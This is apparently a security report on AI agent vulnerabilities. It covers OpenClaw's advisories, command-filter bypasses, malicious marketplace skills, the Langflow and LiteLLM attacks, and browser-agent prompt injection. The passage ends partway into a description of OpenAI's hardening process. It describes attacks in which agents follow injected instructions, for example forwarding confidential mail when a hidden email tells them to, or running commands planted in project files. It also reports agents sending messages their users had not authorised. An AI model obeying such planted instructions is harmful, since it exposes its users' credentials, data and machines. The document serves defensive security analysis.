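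A user writes to OpenClaw through WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging app, and the agent carries out the request on the user's computer by reading files, browsing the web or running commands. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of agent platforms, traces OpenClaw's popularity and its most serious vulnerabilities to the same choices: a familiar chat window, deep access to the operating system, and a marketplace where anyone can publish add-ons. In ordinary use, OpenClaw has all three of the properties that developers should not combine under Meta's Rule of Two.

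### How a message becomes a command

*A Systematic Taxonomy of Security Vulnerabilities in the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), a study from Texas A&M University, divides the program into seven parts. When the owner texts "free up some disk space", for example, the channel system, which has an adapter for each messaging app, checks the sender against the owner's list of permitted people. It passes the message to the central gateway, which authenticates connections and queues requests. The agent runtime then builds the prompt, adding earlier conversation from the memory system and instructions from the plugin system. These include "skills", which are instruction files that anybody can write and publish on a marketplace called ClawHub. The runtime sends the prompt to a language model, usually one hosted by an outside provider.

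The model replies with a request to run a command. The gateway forwards this request to the last part, local execution, which runs on the owner's machine with the owner's permissions. It checks the command against a list of approved commands, asks the owner if necessary, and runs it either in a sandbox or directly on the machine.

Each part of OpenClaw has its own rules for whom and what to trust. For example, the approval step receives only a command, with nothing to show whether the model proposed it in response to the owner's request or to a sentence on a stranger's web page. The runtime also gives a downloaded skill the same authority as the owner's instructions.

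### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

Researchers can report a vulnerability in OpenClaw privately through GitHub, and the maintainers publish an advisory for each report they accept. Suwansathit and colleagues studied 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026, which came in waves of 73, 150 and 247. An earlier version of the study stopped on 25 February with 190 advisories, made up of all 73 from the first wave, which ended on 16 February, and 117 from the second.

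Steinberger gave a total of 535 published advisories on OpenClaw's website as of 30 April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a code audit from the University at Buffalo, collected 602 up to 15 May and recovered the faulty code for 446 of them. Of those 446, 12 were of critical severity, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low.

The February snapshot gives a breakdown by component:

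| Where the flaw was | What that part does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command approval | Decides which commands may run | 46 | 24.2% |
| Gateway | Authenticates and routes requests | 40 | 21.1% |
| Messaging channels | Check who is writing | 35 | 18.4% |
| Files and processes | Read, write and start things on the machine | 30 | 15.8% |
| Sandbox | Isolates commands from the rest of the machine | 17 | 8.9% |
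| Browser tools | Operate a web browser | 10 | 5.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Load add-ons | 7 | 3.7% |
| The model's context | Holds the text that the model reads | 5 | 2.6% |

By 15 April the number of advisories about the model's context had reached 11, or 2.3% of the 470. That is surprisingly low for an agent that reads strangers' messages and web pages, mainly because OpenClaw's security policy excludes reports of prompt injection alone. A report qualifies only if the attack also gets past a boundary that the program is supposed to enforce, such as authentication or the sandbox. Microsoft did something similar when it gave numbered entries to ReLeak's three exits but not to the weakness they share. The 11 advisories are therefore a poor guide to how easily outside text can steer the model. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that a model under an attacker's influence may request a command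 that the rules allow, in which case no check fails.

Most of the early advisories about the context concern text that went into the prompt unchecked, such as a Slack channel's description or a file's name. Another concerned messages between agent sessions, which OpenClaw stored as if the owner had typed them, so an attacker who influenced one session could give orders to others. The maintainers added a record of where each message came from. Ordinary code can use that record reliably, for instance to keep such messages out of long-term memory. The model only gets a short text note before the message, which may not reliably affect how it responds.

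### One assumption behind many bugs

The largest group of advisories concerns command approval. Suwansathit and colleagues trace three of the bugs in this group to one design assumption, that a program can judge whether a command is safe by reading its text. But the shell, a separate program, joins lines, expands abbreviations and fills in values before anything runs, so the command that runs may differ from the one OpenClaw checked.

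The maintainers patched the three bugs between 22 and 24 February. In one, the checker and the shell interpreted a line break differently, and the checker missed a command inside another command. In another, an owner who approved a program for one purpose in effect approved all of the many smaller tools it contained. In the third, a list of forbidden options included an option's full name but not the shortened form that the program also accepted.

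Three reports led to three separate fixes. Each fix was correct, but adding the shortened option to the list does not help a programmer anticipate the next unusual way of writing a command. The multi-tool program needed a new module because the original developers had assumed they could list every program that launches other programs.

A related bug, recorded in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, got a better fix. According to its entry, the bug arose because the check interpreted a command differently from how the machine ran it. The maintainers changed the approval step to refuse commands it can't resolve, and they passed the checked version of the command on to the step that runs it. This narrows the gap between checking and running, which a longer list doesn't do.

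The three bugs are incidental, but the assumption behind them is systemic. A redesign can remove much of this problem, which is not true of prompt injection. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running approved commands without a shell, so that the operating system receives the program's name and each argument as separate items. This resembles the parameterised queries that programmers use against SQL injection.

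Even then the check would have to know what every program does with its arguments. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), which the security firm Trail of Bits published a month before Steinberger released Clawdbot, described this difficulty. Blocking all arguments breaks functions that users need, while blocking only the dangerous ones requires developers to understand hundreds of options across many programs. The effects of some commands also depend on the contents of a file. A command to run a project's tests looks harmless, but it runs whatever the project's build file specifies, and an outside contributor may have edited that file.

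The same pattern turned up in other parts of OpenClaw. Thirteen advisories describe messaging adapters that recognised permitted people by a display name or username instead of the permanent identity number that the platform assigns. Anyone who could take the name could get in. Each adapter had its own code for its own platform, and developers made the same mistake independently. For Telegram, an automated test had confirmed that access by username worked, and the fix reversed the test. A shared function for checking identity, which maintainers could have audited once, would have prevented all thirteen vulnerabilities.

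In another case, OpenClaw had a manually maintained list of settings that the model must not change. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* records that the program gained new settings faster than anyone updated the list, so a model under an attacker's influence could change sensitive settings that were missing from it.

Zhang and colleagues tested how repetitive the bugs were. They wrote detection rules using only advisories published before 1 April, then ran them on 217 later ones. Two widely used general-purpose scanners had together flagged 31% of the later bugs. With the new rules, one scanner flagged 67% and the other 75%. This was a generous measure, since a warning anywhere in a file changed by the fix counted as a hit, but the increase suggests that the later bugs mostly repeated earlier patterns. The rules are not ready for routine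 use. When the researchers ran them on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, 44 were false.

Bugs in different parts of OpenClaw can also combine. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a chain through the gateway in which an attacker who influenced the model could make OpenClaw connect to the attacker's server and hand over its access token. The attacker could then use the token to rewrite the list of approved commands. The advisories rated the individual bugs moderate or high, but together the bugs gave the attacker control of the machine. Scoring each bug separately with CVSS would understate the danger.

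### Other agents with the same weakness

Developers of other agents have made the same assumption about command text. Adversa AI's *GuardFall* surveyed eleven popular open-source agents, not including OpenClaw, as of May 2026 and found that ten left the step between the model's request and the shell open to attack. The techniques for disguising a command are decades old, but it is new for developers to rely on a text filter to stop an agent that reads untrusted material and has its owner's full permissions.

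Ten of the eleven agents were exposed, but for different reasons. Three had a text filter that the researchers bypassed completely. Two had a more careful filter, which split commands up roughly as the shell does but still missed dangerous options and some nested commands. These five shared OpenClaw's assumption about text. The other five either had no automatic filter and relied on a person to approve commands, or ran everything in a sandbox that users could turn off.

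Adversa AI also states two conditions for a successful attack. First, the model must follow the injected instruction. In the live tests, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model refused plainly destructive requests but often carried out the same action when it appeared as a routine step in a project's files. Other models may comply at different rates. Second, the agent must be running without human approval or outside its sandbox. Both are common in automated software testing, where nobody is present to approve anything, and in some agents a settings file inside a malicious project can switch approval off.

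The exception was Continue, a coding assistant. It splits the command as the shell would, looks inside nested commands and asks the user about anything it can't evaluate. In its normal mode, it blocked or asked the user about all 24 of the researchers' live attacks. With automatic approval on, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, because the command-line version of Continue discards the filter's "ask the user" result in that mode. The filter works mostly by flagging commands it can't evaluate, so it needs a user to review them.

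Commercial agents have related problems. *Bad Vibes* (2026), a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, reported more than 70 serious vulnerabilities in coding agents including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and blamed design choices that the products share. In August, at Black Hat USA, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated how to steal credentials from the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own code repositories. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports the same class of vulnerability in all three. The attack came through an "issue", a public bug report that anyone with a GitHub account can write, and the agents were running in their default configurations.

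The three vendors responded differently. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that Anthropic issued several patches during the disclosure process before it assigned a CVE number. Google scored its flaw 10.0, the maximum, and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, even though this broke some existing uses. OpenAI's flaw let one stage of an automated job write instructions into a file that later stages obeyed, much like OpenClaw's mislabelled messages between sessions. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted, so other companies with similar set-ups have to make the change themselves. Novee traced the flaws to trust assumptions in the software around the models, and most of OpenClaw's advisories also concern that software.

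### The backlog, and how the maintainers reduced it

The wave of 150 advisories lasted twelve days, an average of 12.5 a day. Suppose that all 150 arrived as new reports in that time and that the team could close six a day, which is an invented figure. After twelve days the team would have closed 72 and have 78 left. If arrivals then fell to 4.4 a day, the average rate at which OpenClaw published advisories from mid-April to mid-May (132 in 30 days), the backlog would shrink by 1.6 reports a day and take another 49 days to clear. The team would be behind for about two months in total, and some of the waiting reports would be serious.

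This simple model leaves out invalid reports, which somebody still has to read. OpenClaw received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, an average of about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports that claimed a critical vulnerability (87%), compared with 54% of the rest. Typical invalid reports complained that the agent runs commands, or that somebody who already has the access token can misuse it. Steinberger wrote that security work had once meant stopping everything to reproduce and fix a report, and that "fifteen times a day breaks the process".

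By these figures, only 28 reports were neither published nor rejected at the end of April, so the real team had largely caught up with its decisions. Li and colleagues note that in January and February OpenClaw had no security response team and did not require review of skills on ClawHub, even as its contributors multiplied.

The most useful change was probably a written definition of what counts as a security issue. The project's security policy describes whom OpenClaw trusts and which behaviour is intended, so a maintainer can close a bad report by pointing to a rule. Under the triage guide, staff confirm the affected part, the version and the security boundary that the attack crossed, then classify the report as a security issue or as optional hardening. An incident owner then handles it. A flaw is rated critical if it lets someone without a login cross a boundary and gain significant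 control, and high if the attacker needs limited access first.

The maintainers also changed the program and how they release it. They moved functions out of the core into plugins, so that a flaw or a tampered dependency in one of them affects fewer users. They stopped storing passwords and keys where the agent would read them and used references instead. They tightened the lists of permitted senders and commands, which meant losing some features. Steinberger used to make releases alone, but now he and a second person make them together, following a scripted, gated procedure. Automated tests check the agent's behaviour for every proposed change. Companies including NVIDIA, Tencent and OpenAI contributed engineers, tools or computing, which few open-source projects could expect.

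ClawHub was harder to clean up. Li and colleagues cite an early audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and later reporting raised the total to 1,184. Suwansathit and colleagues examined a skill that pretended to provide financial data and got the agent to tell its owner to install malware. No approval check was involved, because the owner, not the agent, ran the program. A patch to OpenClaw can't prevent that, so the defence has to be in the marketplace. In one month the team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation cases, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious.

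### Does a high count only show that people are looking?

Steinberger thinks OpenClaw has so many advisories because it gets so much attention. He wrote that it is "the most-watched AI agent project in the world" and that a CVE against it helps a researcher's career. He is partly right, since an agent with no advisories may just have nobody examining it. Totals also depend on the source. Li and colleagues found that public trackers listed a little over 100 advisories in April, when the project's own list was several times longer.

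But attention only explains how many flaws people find. The maintainers accepted 535 reports as real under their own rules, which exclude reports that show only prompt injection. About a third of the advisories that Zhang and colleagues could analyse were rated high or critical by the maintainers and GitHub's reviewers, who had no incentive to exaggerate. Attention also does not explain why a dozen adapters checked names instead of identity numbers.

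The trend only weakly supports the idea that researchers were working through a fixed stock of old flaws. The total number of advisories rose by 65 in the second half of April and by 67 in the first half of May. That is much slower than in late February, but the rate had stopped falling. One plausible reason is that the program was changing so fast that new flaws replaced the ones the maintainers removed.

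The number of advisories is therefore a bad basis for ranking OpenClaw against other agents, particularly since GuardFall and the Black Hat research found similar weaknesses in products with different histories. The kinds of flaw are better evidence. A buyer can learn more by asking a vendor whether its agent judges a command's safety by its text than by counting the vendor's advisories.

The 746 rejected reports are harder to assess. GitHub does not publish them, so outsiders have to trust the maintainers' judgement, and some rejections depend on what OpenClaw is for. Steinberger designed it for one trusted person per agent, and he considers it part of the design that anyone else who can instruct the agent shares its access to tools. He objected on similar grounds to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, because the researchers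 had disabled default protections. That is a reasonable criticism of the experiment, but many owners do connect the agent to group chats or switch off the protections.

### What users reported

Advisories contain little about how people set up OpenClaw. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) fills some of this gap with reports from users and developers. The York University researchers searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and kept 162 that described a concrete security concern. They added 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository, 43 of which were still open when collected.

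The study found 521 examples of recognised types of weakness. Access problems, such as a gateway open to the internet or an agent with excessive permissions, made up 35.3%. Exposure of sensitive data made up 18.4%, and injection, which in this study includes unchecked input as well as prompt injection, made up 16.7%. In one case, a user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages they had not authorised. Another user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours.

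These are complaints and bug reports, and the researchers did not verify that an attacker could exploit each one. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample, and companies rarely discuss their failures there. The percentages cover only what users and developers raised in public, so the share of installations with each problem remains unknown.

Users also gave each other 543 pieces of advice that the researchers judged concrete enough to count. The most common was to limit what the agent can reach (27%), for example by giving it its own GitHub access that only lets it propose changes. Isolating the agent in a container or on a separate machine was next (17%), followed by monitoring (14%) and caution about skills (12%). Nearly all of this advice is conventional security practice. It gives owners compensating controls that patches don't provide, and most of it would limit the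 damage from a prompt injection as well as from a bug.

Akhond and colleagues argue that OpenClaw should include these protections by default, since users who keep recommending them are making up for what the program lacks. But GitHub reports that users complained when the maintainers tightened the limits on the agent's workspace, and that looser limits made security incidents more likely. Different defaults for different uses would help. An agent that only its owner can message, running on a spare computer with its own accounts, can safely have more freedom than one that has an employee's credentials and answers messages in a company's group chat.

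## Langflow and LiteLLM: ordinary software flaws beneath AI products

OpenClaw is a finished program, but companies that build their own AI products usually start from open-source parts. Langflow is a visual tool in which developers connect models, databases and other services into an application. LiteLLM is a library that routes a program's requests to different companies' models. In March 2026 attackers exploited an incidental vulnerability in Langflow and published poisoned copies of LiteLLM, whose own source code was sound. Neither attack required influencing a model. Both problems could be fixed completely, Langflow's with a patch, so the damage depended on how fast people acted.

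### Langflow: running a stranger's code

In Langflow, a developer builds a "flow" by linking boxes on a screen, and each box can contain Python code. The developer can make a flow public so that visitors can run it without an account. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), from the cloud security company's research team, explains how this feature let attackers in. The web address that builds public flows also accepted flow definitions from visitors, so a stranger could send a flow containing any Python code and the server would run it. The server required no login and did not sandbox the code, so an attacker needed only a single web request.

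Langflow deliberately let anyone run public flows without logging in. It should not have accepted code with the request, because a visitor only needs to run the flow that its owner saved. According to VPN Central's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours*, the project's advisory lists versions up to 1.8.1 as vulnerable and 1.9.0 as fixed.

The advisory came out at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Sysdig set up decoy servers with the vulnerable software within hours and recorded the first attack at 16:04 the next day, 20 hours after publication. Nobody had published a working exploit by then, but the advisory named the vulnerable address and explained how code got in, which was all the attackers needed. Leaving out those details would have hurt defenders too, because Sysdig advised anyone who couldn't update to block that same address.

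The first attackers only ran a command that showed whether a server was vulnerable. Four of the six internet addresses that Sysdig saw in 48 hours sent the same test, so one person may have been behind all four. Others looked through the server's files and tried to install more software. At 20:55, 25 hours after the advisory, one attacker copied a server's environment variables, the settings where programs often keep database passwords and keys for AI and cloud services. Sysdig's decoy servers can't show how many real companies lost data. They also can't show attacks from before Sysdig set them up, so the first attack may have come less than 20 hours after the advisory.

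In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that attackers had exploited a Langflow flaw that let them run code. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, describes attackers using two more Langflow flaws to steal credentials, install cryptocurrency miners and try to reach other machines. VulnCheck identified 28 exploited vulnerabilities in AI products in the first half of 2026.

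### Twenty hours against several weeks

Few organisations patch within a day. Sysdig puts the median time to deploy a patch at about 20 days, without giving a source. Synack, a security testing company, measured a mean of 38 days among its customers in 2025, down from 63 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). CISA added the new Langflow flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March and gave US federal agencies two weeks, until 8 April, to fix it, as The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) reports.

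| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Langflow advisory to first recorded attack | 20 hours |
| Langflow advisory to first recorded theft of secrets | 25 hours |
| Langflow advisory to CISA's listing | 8 days |
| Langflow advisory to CISA's deadline for federal agencies | 22 days |
| Median time to deploy a patch (Sysdig) | About 20 days |
| Mean time to repair in 2025 (Synack's customers) | 38 days |

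How long a fix takes depends heavily on who installs it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) followed 87,865 websites after the maintainers of PHP, a language many websites run on, fixed a serious flaw in October 2026. Within two days, 96% of the sites whose hosting company managed PHP had a fixed version. On cloud servers, where each owner installs updates, 13% had one after two days and 23% after two weeks. Many of the cloud sites that didn't update were already several releases behind. Langflow is more like the cloud servers. Sysdig notes that data science teams often install it themselves and may not patch it on the same schedule as the company's main systems.

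It is less clear whether attacks are getting faster in general. Sysdig presents its 20 hours as part of a collapse in the time to exploitation, citing Zero Day Clock figures that put the median at 771 days in 2018 and hours in 2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. But *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study of a decade of public records, found no noticeable change. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of publication, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Garrity's median, which includes flaws that attackers began exploiting much later, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026.

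These medians cover different sets of flaws, so they don't directly contradict each other. The first few days were already dangerous before AI tools began finding many flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite Mandiant's estimates that the mean time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. Langflow's 20 hours is therefore weak evidence that AI has sped up attackers, but strong evidence that a monthly patching schedule is too slow for a server like this one.

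A team that can't patch in time can put Langflow behind a firewall or a login page, or turn off public flows. It can also watch for what attackers do once inside, such as reading password files or connecting to unfamiliar servers. Sysdig, which sells this kind of monitoring, points out that it works even if the team doesn't know the flaw. The point is sound, because the attackers in Sysdig's records behaved much alike once they could run commands.

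### LiteLLM: tampered releases

The LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that the project ran in its automated build process and that attackers had compromised. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM said it believed the attackers, a group called TeamPCP, used credentials stolen through Trivy to get into its publishing process. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) identifies the stolen credential as a token for PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install libraries. The attackers used it to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They never changed the source code on GitHub, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the attack.

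Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both searched the machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. The second version also added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM. A bug made this file start copies of itself without limit, which crashed a machine at FutureSearch, whose researchers then discovered the attack.

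LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Integrity360's timeline puts the discovery at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload, so the two accounts don't quite fit. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the library up to 16:00 to check, and its *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) gives that as the time by which the project and PyPI had deleted the packages.

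LiteLLM's notice doesn't give the number of downloads. CipherWatch's *TeamPCP Backdoors LiteLLM on PyPI* (2026) puts the library's usual rate at three million a day. If downloads were spread evenly, there would be about 83,000 in 40 minutes (3,000,000 × 40 ÷ 1,440). This is only a rough guide to the number of bad copies. Projects that had pinned LiteLLM to an exact version would not have received the new versions, and a single company's automated builds can download a library hundreds of times.

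Pinning also protected users of the project's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the LiteLLM gateway. People who had never chosen to install LiteLLM were the most likely to miss the problem. Agent frameworks and other AI tools often install it as a dependency, and could bring in the bad version if they didn't pin LiteLLM to a safe one.

A company that installed every new release immediately would have closed the Langflow flaw early, but it could also have installed the poisoned LiteLLM release. A reasonable compromise is to pin versions, wait a few days before installing routine releases, and update immediately when a security fix affects an exposed system. The waiting period works only if someone else installs the release first and notices the problem, as FutureSearch did.

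### Patching does not recover stolen credentials

Removing the bad LiteLLM package stops further theft, but the attackers keep what they have already copied. The project told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised and to "rotate" it (issue a new one and cancel the old one). Users also had to look for the file that runs at start-up, and check build logs and deployments for the two versions. NHS England (2026) gave health organisations similar instructions and told them to report any compromise to its security operations centre immediately.

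LiteLLM's maintainers had to replace their own credentials too. They also hired Mandiant to investigate and paused releases until 30 March, when they published version 1.83.0 through a rebuilt process with stricter separation between stages. If their account of Trivy is right, LiteLLM was one of a series of projects in which the attackers used credentials from one compromised project to compromise the next.

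The same applies to Langflow. Suppose an attacker copies a server's database password on 18 March and the company updates Langflow on 20 March. A scanner that checks version numbers now reports the server as fixed, but the attacker can still open the database if it accepts connections from outside. A repair ticket should stay open until somebody has replaced the server's secrets and checked whether anyone used the old ones.

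Attackers increasingly want credentials more than control of a machine. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that attempts to steal credentials rose from about 1% of the exploitation VulnCheck recorded in January to between 25% and 35% in September and October. Keys for AI services are still a small part of this. VulnCheck has counted 1,756 attempts to get them since May, most often for OpenAI and Anthropic accounts, compared with about 99,000 records of credential harvesting of all kinds in October alone. But attackers are starting to look for AI keys sooner after they first exploit a flaw. This took months with older Langflow flaws and less than a week with newer ones.

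### Twice as many vulnerabilities, about as many urgent ones

Langflow and LiteLLM needed attention in a year when security teams had far more vulnerability reports to read than before. VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs published in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Lbath and colleagues found that the monthly number nearly quadrupled between January and October. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Only 2.4–2.8% of the year's records name an AI system as the finder, but that share is a minimum because most records name no tool.

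VulnCheck also estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of exploited ones by mid-November, and 1,363 ÷ 100,222 ≈ 1.4%. This is not the chance that attackers will use a new flaw, because many of the 1,363 date from earlier years and attackers may yet use flaws published this autumn. Zero Day Clock declines to divide exploited flaws by CVEs, partly because the count of CVEs grows whenever more organisations gain the right to issue them.

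The share has been steady during 2026, but it was 2.7% in late 2023, according to Garrity's figures. It fell because the number of published flaws grew much faster than the number of exploited ones. The number of flaws attacked soon after publication is a more useful measure. About 200 of those published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Security teams have roughly as many urgent flaws as before, but have to find them among twice as many records.

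Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 monthly release and nearly 1,100 in November's, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). October's total exceeded that of every earlier full year, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). In May, Microsoft had predicted in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* that releases would keep growing "for some time", and credited its own staff and AI tools with a greater share of the finds.

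### Found, reported and not yet fixed

Microsoft can repair its own code, but an outsider who finds a flaw has to persuade someone else to fix it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were public. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger listed 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

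These figures probably understate the number of fixes. Lbath and colleagues, using Anthropic's dashboard, found 464 fixes among 1,871 reports that an outside firm had reviewed first, and 165 among 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and concluded that part of it rests on a misreading. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. Even on the higher count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight reported flaws.

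The gap between 25% and 5% in Anthropic's two groups suggests that checking reports first helps. In other programmes, maintainers fixed 58–94% of reports that finders had selected carefully, but at most 26% of those sent in bulk. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in the software they cover and the severity of the flaws, so the reporting method may not explain the whole difference. Still, bulk reports move work onto maintainers. VulnCheck notes that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

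Leaving a reported flaw unfixed is riskier than it used to be. Coordinated disclosure relies on nobody else finding the flaw while the maintainer works on it, and one older estimate put the chance of rediscovery at 5.7% a year. But the team behind OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers, has several times seen other researchers independently find bugs that AI tools had already identified. The team now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. In October, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date.

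### Deciding what to fix first

No team can treat every flaw as urgent, so many teams now give priority to those that attackers are known to use. Suppose a company has 1,000 open flaws and can fix 50 a week. If those flaws resemble this year's records, about 560 are high or critical on the CVSS scale, and attackers are using about 14. Assume that 10 of those 14 are high or critical and 4 are medium.

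If the team works through the list by severity, it needs 560 ÷ 50 ≈ 11 weeks for the high and critical flaws. The 10 exploited flaws scattered among them wait five to six weeks on average, and the 4 exploited flaws rated medium wait longer than 11 weeks. If the team first compares its list with a catalogue of exploited flaws, it can fix all 14 in two working days. The order of the remaining 986 then matters much less.

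Medium severity scores can understate the risk of credential theft. In VulnCheck's data on credential theft, medium-severity flaws made up 6% of the flaws attackers used but 23% of the attempts. One of them, which exposes the logs of the Laravel web framework, scores only 5.3, even though logs can contain passwords.

One weakness of this method is that a flaw enters a catalogue only after somebody has seen an attack. The Langflow flaw would not have been among the 14 on 18 March, and CISA listed it a week after Sysdig first recorded an attack. The choice of catalogue also matters, because VulnCheck saw attacks on 61 of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of the year and CISA had listed only 12 of those.

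Teams therefore also need a way to spot flaws that attackers are likely to use next. CISA dropped its fixed repair deadlines in June 2026. In its new directive, it asks agencies to weigh evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and whether the system is open to the internet. Agencies may have only three days to fix the most urgent cases. On the day of its advisory, the Langflow flaw already met the last three criteria on any server open to the internet. Microsoft similarly advises its customers to triage "by exposure and impact, not raw count".

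The flaws lower on the list still need fixing. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote working attacks on browsers within hours of a public patch, and attackers may soon do this routinely. Automatic updates handle these flaws with the least effort, though the LiteLLM case suggests waiting a short time before installing each new release.

### Knowing what is installed

Every step so far depends on the company knowing that it uses Langflow or LiteLLM. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, including those that other components bring in. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and hosted AI services. To be useful in an emergency, it must also record where each component runs, whether it is reachable from the internet, who installs its updates and which credentials it holds.

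On the afternoon of 24 March, a company with a record of the exact versions each build installed could search it for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. If it found them on one test server, it could look up the nine keys stored there and replace them before evening. A company that searched only its source code for "litellm" would miss the library if an agent framework had brought it in. It would then have to go through its build logs, and LiteLLM did not publish scripts for this, written by a volunteer, until 25 March. By then the attackers could have had that company's keys for a day.

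The second company needed a dated record from the build itself, not a list of the libraries its developers chose, because the same unpinned instruction installed a clean version in the morning and a poisoned one an hour later. With Langflow, the more common problem is that nobody told the security team about the server. Sysdig recommends an inventory of AI tools because teams often set them up outside the normal security review and give them access to many other services.

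The evidence for inventories is mostly expert advice. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences and found no measurement of how much an inventory helps. An inventory shortens the time until a company starts replacing keys, but it can't prevent a theft that takes minutes. A company that doesn't know which keys a server held will either replace too few or have to replace them all.

The entries for models have a different use, because a company can't patch a model against prompt injection. If each entry notes which products use the model and which of those products read text from outsiders, the inventory can record lasting weaknesses that the CVE system doesn't cover.

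## Browser agents from OpenAI and Anthropic: automated attacks and repeated retraining

Langflow's maintainers removed their flaw with a patch, but no comparable patch exists for prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in text written by a stranger. The company that trains the model can still make these attacks fail more often. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both offer agents that operate a web browser, repeatedly attack their own agents, retrain the models on the attacks that worked and release the new versions. Anthropic also publishes how often its test attacks succeed.

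### What a logged-in agent exposes

A browser agent looks at web pages and clicks, scrolls and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's agent is called "agent mode" and is built into ChatGPT Atlas, the web browser OpenAI launched in October 2025. Anthropic's agent is a Chrome extension that began as a pilot called Claude for Chrome in August 2025 and opened to all Max subscribers that November. Anthropic says the extension, now called Claude in Chrome, is still in beta in the browser. Anthropic also offers it through Claude Cowork and Claude Code.

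When someone logs in to a mailbox, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser and treats later requests with that cookie as coming from the user. Browsers keep sites apart, so a page about hotels can't read the mail in the next tab. An agent weakens this separation because it can read the hotel page and then act in the mailbox. If the hotel page contains an instruction to forward a message and the model follows it, the mail service receives what looks like an ordinary request from the user.

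Anthropic gives two reasons why browsing is riskier than other work that involves untrusted text. Any page, advertisement or embedded document may contain an attack, and an agent that follows the attacker's instructions can do harm in many ways, such as filling in forms or downloading files. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to draft replies to meeting requests. One email contains white text on a white background telling Claude to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before it drafts anything.

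An agent in a logged-in browser has all three properties that Meta's Rule of Two warns against combining. Within days of Atlas's launch, Fortune (2025) reported that several people had posted working injections against it on social media, including one that tampered with the user's clipboard.

### OpenAI's loop

OpenAI had built defences into Atlas before the launch, and in December 2025 it shipped a security update after its own testing had turned up a new class of injection. It described the process behind the update in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The loop has five steps:

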